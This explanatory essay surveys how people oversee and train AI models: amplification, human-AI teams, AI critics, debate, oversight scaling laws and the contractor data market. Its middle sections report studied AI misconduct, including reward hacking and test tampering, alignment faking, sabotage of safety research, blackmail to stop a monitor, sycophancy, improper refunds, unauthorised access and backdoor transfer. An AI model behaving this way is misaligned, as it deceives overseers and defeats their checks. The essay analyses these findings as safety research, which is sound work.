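By the end, the model may know far more medicine than the doctor does. She contributes by choosing how to divide problems and weigh the answers. Christiano and colleagues argue that a person has to be involved because nothing else defines a good answer. The rules of Go define winning, but here only the doctor's choices define the goal.

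They tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one problem, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after, say, 20 shuffles. The algorithm asks where the item is after 10 shuffles, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as when it was trained on the true answers. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, while the algorithm had to demonstrate how to divide a problem only 6,000 to 24,000 times. That is roughly a thousandth as many, well within Sutskever's 1%, though real problems are much harder to divide.

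### What the method assumes

Amplification works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, and Christiano and colleagues give 10% as an example that would be enough. But the model must also keep most of the improvement when it learns to answer directly. Suppose teamwork makes answers 10% better on some scale and imitation then loses 3% of their quality. Each round multiplies the quality by

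1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067

so it almost doubles in ten rounds. If imitation loses 10%, the product is 0.99, and the model gets slightly worse each time.

A commenter on Christiano's essay thought making the imitation step safe was the hardest part of the approach. A model could reproduce the doctor's answers to familiar questions without learning what she was trying to achieve, and then go wrong on unfamiliar ones.

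Another commenter objected that even a badly played game of Go has a real winner, which keeps the network's forecasts from drifting away from the truth, while amplification has no such check. The respondent conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense, and said this was part of the motivation for the toy experiments. The doctor can check the simplest answers herself, but the hospital's recommendation rests on many layers of answers that nobody has checked.

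Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the toy experiments can't show whether people can divide real problems usefully. Some mistakes also appear only when the parts are combined. For example, the cost estimate might include patients whom the answer about safety had ruled out, even though each answer would look fine separately.

### Mixed teams usually do worse than their better member

Research on people working with AI gives some reason to doubt that adding a person helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is roughly

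g = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

so a g of −0.23 means that teams scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Teams against people alone | +0.64 |
| Teams against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the task was to choose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, when the task was to create something | +0.19 |
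| The same, when people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The last row matters most because it describes the situation people will increasingly be in.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

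In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The poor average is therefore mostly evidence against letting a weaker judge overrule a stronger one. Three experiments instead divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was small and not statistically significant.

Combining a person's answers with a model's also helps only if the two make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses this condition for rules that combine finished answers using each side's confidence. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. If they fail on the same cases, no way of choosing between their answers can do better than 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time, so a perfect way of choosing would be right 96% of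 the time. An AI judge that has learned from people's ratings will probably share some of their mistakes, which leaves people with less to add.

### Giving people only the cases where the AI is unsure

A person doesn't have to be better than the AI overall to be useful. Suppose an AI judge is right 90% of the time. It is confident in 80% of cases and gets 97.5% of those right, but it gets only 60% of the rest right. If it keeps the confident cases, then

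overall accuracy = 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × accuracy on the rest

| Who judges the rest | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60% | 90% |
| People who are right 75% of the time | 75% | 93% |
| People who are right 55% of the time | 55% | 89% |

If an AI gives people the fifth of cases it is least confident about, and it would get 60% of those right, people who get 75% of them right raise overall accuracy by three percentage points. They improve the result as long as they do better than 60% on those cases, even if they would do much worse than the AI across all cases. The AI must also be less accurate when it is less confident. If it were right 90% of the time regardless of its confidence, giving a fifth of the cases to people who are right 75% of the time would reduce overall accuracy to 87%.

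In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. Their AI judge splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence and gives a verdict. It repeats this 50 times, and its confidence is the share of usable attempts that agree with the most common verdict.

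The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters, recruited online without being tested on fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the raters' majority vote instead. On those 280 sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

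That is about 30 more correct verdicts. At the experiment's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings per hour, rating the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because Jain and colleagues chose a cut-off that worked well on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

The correct answers came from a separate group of high-quality human raters. So the AI was better than a typical rater, but the experiment couldn't have shown that it was better than the people who supplied the answers. A developer could still need those people long after typical raters stopped being useful.

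Jain and colleagues then gave raters help from the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. When raters saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on it too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person there. Raters did better when they saw only the search results and quoted evidence. This helped them when the AI was right without misleading them when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

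The evidence stopped helping raters as they gained practice, and the forms of help that pointed more strongly towards an answer made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep measuring which cases people should judge and what they should see, since both the raters and the AI change.

### An AI critic for human reviewers

People can also review a model's work while another model points out possible faults, as DeepSeek's experts did with proofs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

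To train CriticGPT, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and wrote a description of each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings much as InstructGPT did. A person who has planted a bug can recognise whether a critique finds it, even if she would never have noticed it in someone else's code. People can therefore train a critic that is better at finding bugs than they are.

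In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors reviewed code that contained planted bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough reviews, and other contractors preferred these to unaided reviews more than 60% of the time.

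But the teams' reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly made the reviews more accurate. The teams reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone, though more than people did alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. They were useful for removing problems that CriticGPT had invented, so they will have less to do if AI critics stop inventing problems.

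McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a convincing but mistaken critique. Still, a human label in a training set can be wrong in ways that another person is unlikely to catch.

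The code in these experiments was short, and the researchers didn't train a model on the improved reviews. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They note that this might not hold if critics introduce consistent errors, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

A contractor can often confirm a bug once somebody has pointed it out. Scalable oversight methods try to extend this ability so that a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system. According to McAleese and colleagues, an encouraging early study by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 found that people working with a model answered exam and reading-comprehension questions more accurately than people or models did alone.

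In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. For the hospital, one would argue for the new drug and the other for warfarin, and each would gain by exposing errors in the other's case. The doctor could then focus on the disputed points instead of checking everything.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. McAleese and colleagues report that judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which matters because persuasive models could have misled them instead. But these judges were weaker only because they hadn't read the story. A doctor could lack information in the same way, or could be unable to follow the argument. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Jain and colleagues conclude from other experiments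 that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training, which doesn't use debate, in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one to see whether the stronger model can become better than its supervisor. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system.

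Whether a strong model can do better than the weak judge whose labels it learns from depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose the judge labels 75% of cases correctly. If its errors are random, they contain no pattern to learn, so the strong model may learn only the correct rule and score well above 75%. If the errors come from always preferring longer replies, the strong model can learn that preference perfectly. The labels alone wouldn't show which had happened, because a model that copied the judge's bias would agree with them more often than one that had learned the correct rule.

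### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how far ahead a system can get before a weaker overseer fails. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat an overseer. Models filled every role, so the results don't measure human judges directly. The researchers measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies. A model rated 400 points below another wins about 9% of comparisons. Using results from many pairings, the researchers fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed.

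| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Guessing would succeed 50% of the time in the debate game, so the judge's apparent success there is hardly better than chance. Random play would almost never succeed in the other games.

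These estimates allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If ten independent checks each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. In some of the hypothetical games that Engels and colleagues simulated, adding steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%, but when the stronger side had a large advantage, a single check was best.

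The percentages are extrapolated from the fitted lines, and the game results are less discouraging than the table suggests. In the code game, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. Stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed about the same. But the models were playing roles the researchers had assigned, and a model trained to deceive might do it better.

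The calculation for a chain of overseers treats each check as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that errors in one step could affect the next. If an overseer misses a fault in the model it checks, and that model becomes the next overseer, the fault may pass every later check too.

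## Do errors and unwanted behaviour pass from one model to the next?

A fault can pass from one model to the next through training examples that the first model wrote or scored, even if no overseer passes it on. The safety argument for keeping people involved is that a checker built from the same kind of model may share the fault and miss it. Unlike model collapse, which makes a model visibly worse, such a fault can spread while test scores improve.

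Say that 1% of the replies a model writes for its successor wrongly tell people on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. A check removes some of these replies, and training then doubles the share that got through:

next share = current share × 2 × (1 − fraction the check catches)

The flaw grows by half in each generation if a check catches a quarter of the bad replies, and shrinks by half if it catches three quarters.

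| Generation | Check catches a quarter | Check catches three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.001% |

The doubling is an invented figure, and growth would have to slow as the share approached 100%. But the problem can grow even when a check removes many bad replies. Adding more checks helps only if they don't all miss the same faults, as with DeepSeek's repeated checks of a proof.

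Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both get wrong. The two choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

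Using another company's model as the checker may not help much. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation would appear among any forecasters, since an unexpected event makes them all wrong in the same direction. A checker can also adopt a mistake from the model it is checking. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic found that one type of AI monitor would have missed the most worrying case because the monitor also accepted the model's mistaken reasoning.

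### Cheating and goblins in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a flaw of about 1%. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A program tests the answer, but the model can also pass by tampering with the test or the problem.

The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were cheats, which the filter couldn't remove because they had passed too.

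Eight other models were then trained on the game by reinforcement learning. Without o4-mini's examples, only two of them learned to cheat. When the other models imitated the examples first, they still almost never cheated at the start, but reinforcement learning rewarded the cheats they did try. Two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero after the same training, so the outcome also depends on the model.

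A program that did the arithmetic would have caught all of these cheats without human help. The researchers had such a program but used it only to measure the cheating.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless flaw that spread through OpenAI's models in a similar way, as they mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", because the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour replies that mentioned such creatures.

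The habit then appeared in replies without the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never launched with that setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI found many goblins in the example answers used to train it. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers contributed to the habit, but doesn't say how much of the increase this caused. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source.

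OpenAI began investigating only because users complained about the model's overfamiliar tone. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the investigation to cover those mentions too. OpenAI's coding model, Codex, then helped find the reward that caused them.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

People can spot a goblin by reading the data, but some traits pass through data that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

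1. A teacher model gets an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it has become more likely to say "cat".

Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's output then tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

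Later work shows that this is a matter of degree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small Pythia models, whose starting weights and training order are known. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column covers only the students that scored higher than every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the probability of naming the animal |
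|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Errors and unwanted behaviour can pass between models that don't share a starting model, but the transfer is usually slight. The risk is higher when a developer trains a new version from the same base model as its teacher.

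Part of the hidden signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. Nobody could see this pattern in a single list. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents learn from cleaned records of another agent's work, an auditor could approve every record and still miss a signal in the collection as a whole.

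Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. In their experiments it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the opening instructions used in training, but 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) can also be passed on this way, although its authors can't explain why transfer is strong in some settings and weak in others.

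Human reviewers would do no better than the filter did. It is more useful to test how the student behaves, or to choose a teacher whose starting point differs from the student's.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learn to cheat in training can start to misbehave elsewhere. They gave models hints about how to exploit coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that were open to reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

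Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. They scored its misconduct on ten measures, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, and the five runs finished with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

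One remedy from Anthropic's study also worked here. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't learned to cheat, probably because it no longer learned to associate its own conduct with wrongdoing.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, using about 56,000 documents written by Claude models. Its answers in interviews and debates then supported that view, as intended. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. A developer who only questioned the model would have thought the machine-written data had worked.

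How far misconduct spreads varies a lot between experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) only partly reproduced the Anthropic result at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and acknowledged that low rates of misconduct and wide margins of error made some of their results hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes cheating without severe misconduct. Jose and Stastny also did not train a successor on the cheating model's output, though Khalifa's results suggest that at least the cheating could be passed on.

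### Systems that improve themselves and get less safe

Unwanted behaviour can also arise without deliberate loopholes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that change themselves by training on their own data, storing memories, building tools, and rearranging how they work.

Models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe on every safety test reported for them, although the tasks they wrote for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute Zero training. These results only compare each model before and after training, so they don't show that the lack of people caused the decline. Training on human-written programming tasks might also have weakened a model's refusals.

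A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model kept notes on strategies that had worked in three rounds of ordinary software tasks. It refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests before it had the notes and 54.4% with them. When told to treat the notes as references rather than rules, it refused 66.9%.

In another test, a customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds to customers who shouldn't have received them. The customers were simulated, but real ones could easily have taught it the same behaviour.

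### Faults that come from people

Human feedback can introduce faults of its own. The best-known is sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues studied pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or agreed with the user, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people chose. The model predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model did. Other things being equal, people favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs.

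More recent studies attribute less of the sycophancy to these comparisons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open models through training and found that much of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining and imitation, and that training on preferences often added little or nothing. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), preferred replies are somewhat more validating on average, but the difference is often largest where agreeing with the user is appropriate.

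Preferences can still do damage when a developer gives them too much weight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

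The checks before release also relied on what users liked. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

More human ratings of the same kind would have made this worse, but the judgement of testers who knew what the model was supposed to be like could have stopped the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's written specification, which has a section against sycophancy.

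### Repairs by automated researchers

AI can also remove faults, including some that people helped to create. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy and other failures with little human help. In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). It covered ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking.

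For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results. They couldn't use answers from a stronger model. Three to five public benchmarks supplied the score, which for each benchmark was

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

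A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, and the people closed 20%. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no difference.

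Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a fair comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning a method to get a better score, but none of these attempts became a reported result. The method works only for failures that people can already measure. People had also chosen the benchmarks and inspected samples from each one.

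In a test closer to the question of successive models, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. A somewhat weaker model can therefore repair much of what is wrong with a stronger one, at least when it has an audit showing what to look for. In the main experiments, however, Claude models proposed the methods, watched for cheating and judged the simulated conversations, so a problem they all tend to miss could have gone unnoticed at every stage.

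### Data, checks and authority

None of this gives developers much safety reason to keep using people as a source of data. Human ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and automated researchers reduced sycophancy in a small model mostly by training it on its own rewritten answers.

There is a better case for using people as a check, though the check has to be independent, not necessarily human. In the number game, arithmetic was enough. But programs and benchmarks test for faults that someone has already thought of, and OpenAI wasn't testing for goblins or sycophancy when people first noticed them. Human testers are useful for now because they notice things that nobody asked them to look for. AI auditors might learn to do that too, but they would need to differ enough from the model they audit to be an independent check.

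People also have to decide what counts as a fault, and better measurement wouldn't have settled that for the goblins or for GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI says that people find the goblins delightful or annoying, and many users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Chen's automated repairs raised a similar question. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' rule allowed these drops because they were within the margin of error, but someone still has to decide how much usefulness to give up for a more honest model.

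OpenAI says that choosing the values AI systems should ultimately embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input". A capable model could inform that debate or predict its outcome. If the model also made the final decision, a fault inherited from its predecessor could change the standard people would need to recognise that fault.

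## What human work do AI developers still pay for?

In 2022, about 40 contractors supplied the example answers and rankings for InstructGPT. By August 2026, one supplier, Mercor, was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day to produce training data, according to a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Contractors used to spend much of their time writing helpful replies and rating the chatbot's replies. The Verge and New York Magazine reported that chatbots trained this way sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work, in an investigation 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A computer could test code but not a financial analysis, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals define good work in their fields, usually in a rubric.

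### One task from start to finish

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, now trains chatbots through Mercor. As Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports, she takes scenarios from her decades of practice and writes questions as both patients and doctors would ask them. One example is a parent asking whether a child with a cough or fever should see a doctor. Going by what contractors told The Verge, a task built on that question would go roughly like this:

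1. The expert writes the request, adding whatever details the answer depends on, such as the child's age.
2. On some projects, she tries it on the current model. If the model answers well, she has to make the request harder, because the client only wants "stumpers", requests that the model fails.
3. She writes an ideal reply, known as the golden output. She may also have to explain each step towards it in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud.
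4. She lists the criteria for a good reply. One might be that it names the symptoms that need urgent care.
5. Other contractors review the rubric.
6. The client receives the finished task and trains its model on it, with the score against the rubric as the reward.

Steps 1 to 4 can take hours. At $105 an hour, about Mercor's average, four hours of work cost $420, or 42 cents per attempt if the model attempts the task 1,000 times.

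Some projects recreate an entire workplace. A team of consultants or bankers gets its own email accounts, calendars and chat, and produces a hundred or more files for an imaginary business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. Another team then uses the files to write tasks that the model fails. One contractor's team was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests there may be more than a hundred of these projects.

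### The size of the market

Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). He also said that gross sales had reached $250 million in the latest month, an annual rate of $3 billion (NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). These are the company's own figures, and gross sales include payments to contractors.

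Its competitor Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to a Fast Company report cited by the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Forbes values Surge at about $24 billion. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook gave CNN an estimate of at least $17 billion for the whole industry.

The number of people who do this work is unclear. In his announcement, Foody claims that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Earlier in the year, he told Fast Company that the network had more than 100,000. According to the Verge investigation, Mercor says about 30,000 people work in a typical week.

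The pay figures suggest that the lowest number, 30,000, is the best guide to how many people are active. Mercor pays out $4 million a day, or $28 million a week, which covers about 267,000 hours at its average rate. That is about nine hours a week for each of 30,000 people, or about 6,700 full-time jobs in total. This fits Fortune's (2026) report that some contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Among five million people, $4 million a day would be 80 cents each. The five million may include everyone who has ever signed up.

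Pay varies widely. Some of the rates below come from Dagens PS, which took them from Fast Company and Mercor's website. The others come from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which draws on The New York Times.

| Work | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks, across the industry | 12–25 |
| Average AI trainer, across the industry | 31 |
| Reviewing AI search results | About 50 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60–150 |
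| Average at Mercor | 105–125, depending on the source |
| Doctors at Mercor | 110–250 |
| A psychiatry expert at Mercor | Up to 350 |
| Management consultants and investment bankers at Surge | 300–500 |
| Some roles for venture-capital partners | Up to 1,000 |

Advertised rates can be well above what people earn. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that one company offered Swedish-speaking data labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. A television writer who worked for Mercor told The Verge that he read instructions with his timer off and kept working unpaid when a task ran over, because he was afraid of losing his place on the project.

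### Some of the human data comes from AI

Clients pay these rates for expertise they can't get from a model, so the data companies forbid contractors to use AI. Mercor requires its contractors to install software that tracks their computer activity, partly to enforce this ban.

People hired to write training data sometimes use chatbots to do it. One retail specialist's job was to write prompts that chatbots couldn't answer. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, had that chatbot make it sound more human.

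Researchers had measured the same habit among lower-paid workers soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up study by Veselovsky and colleagues put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, roughly halved that share. Summaries written with AI were good but similar to one another, while those from workers asked not to use AI left out more of the key information.

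These rates may not apply to doctors paid $200 an hour, and nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for expert work. But the retail specialist's account suggests that high pay doesn't remove the temptation when deadlines are tight.

When an expert uses AI to write part of a task, the damage depends on which part. A stumper is useful if it is a fair question that the model gets wrong, even if an AI wrote it. With a rubric, the client is paying for the expert's own view of what a good reply must contain. If she takes her criteria from ChatGPT, the client pays $100 an hour for a model's opinion, believing it to be hers.

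### What developers disclose

Nvidia has been unusually exact about how much of its data came from people. Its 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, an open model, says that models generated more than 98% of the data for the imitation and preference stages of training. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for imitation and half for preferences. These proportions are close to Sutskever's, although the preference examples also trained a reward model that helped select the synthetic data.

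Chinese developers have since published detailed accounts of their methods, but these say less about proportions:

- DeepSeek's V3 report (2024) says that an earlier model wrote replies to requests such as creative writing, and that human annotators checked them. For V3.2 (2025), an automated process produced more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks.
- Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes training the model to use software with about 3,000 real tools and more than 20,000 synthetic ones. People annotated some of the imitation data, and both people and models judged its quality.
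- Zhipu's GLM-4.5 report (2025) combines rule-based rewards and AI feedback with a reward model trained on human preferences.
- Xiaomi's first MiMo report (2025) relies on 130,000 maths and programming problems that a program can check.

These descriptions count different things, so they can't be used to calculate a human share. A calculation would also require deciding whether a task is human if a person wrote the original problem and a model rewrote it, and whether a reply that a model wrote and a person approved counts as half human.

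The leading closed laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists data from paid contractors and data generated internally, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions material from human trainers, but neither gives amounts. The suppliers can't easily provide the missing figures. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Mercor customers. But Mercor's contractors work on code-named projects for someone they know only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to reveal who it is even if they find out. Outsiders therefore have to judge the demand for human work mostly from what the suppliers earn.

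### Rising sales and short projects

Human work is still valuable, judging by what AI developers pay for it. The Information obtained a financial document showing that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build AI models (茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). These companies are buying more human work even though their own models can write and grade data very cheaply.

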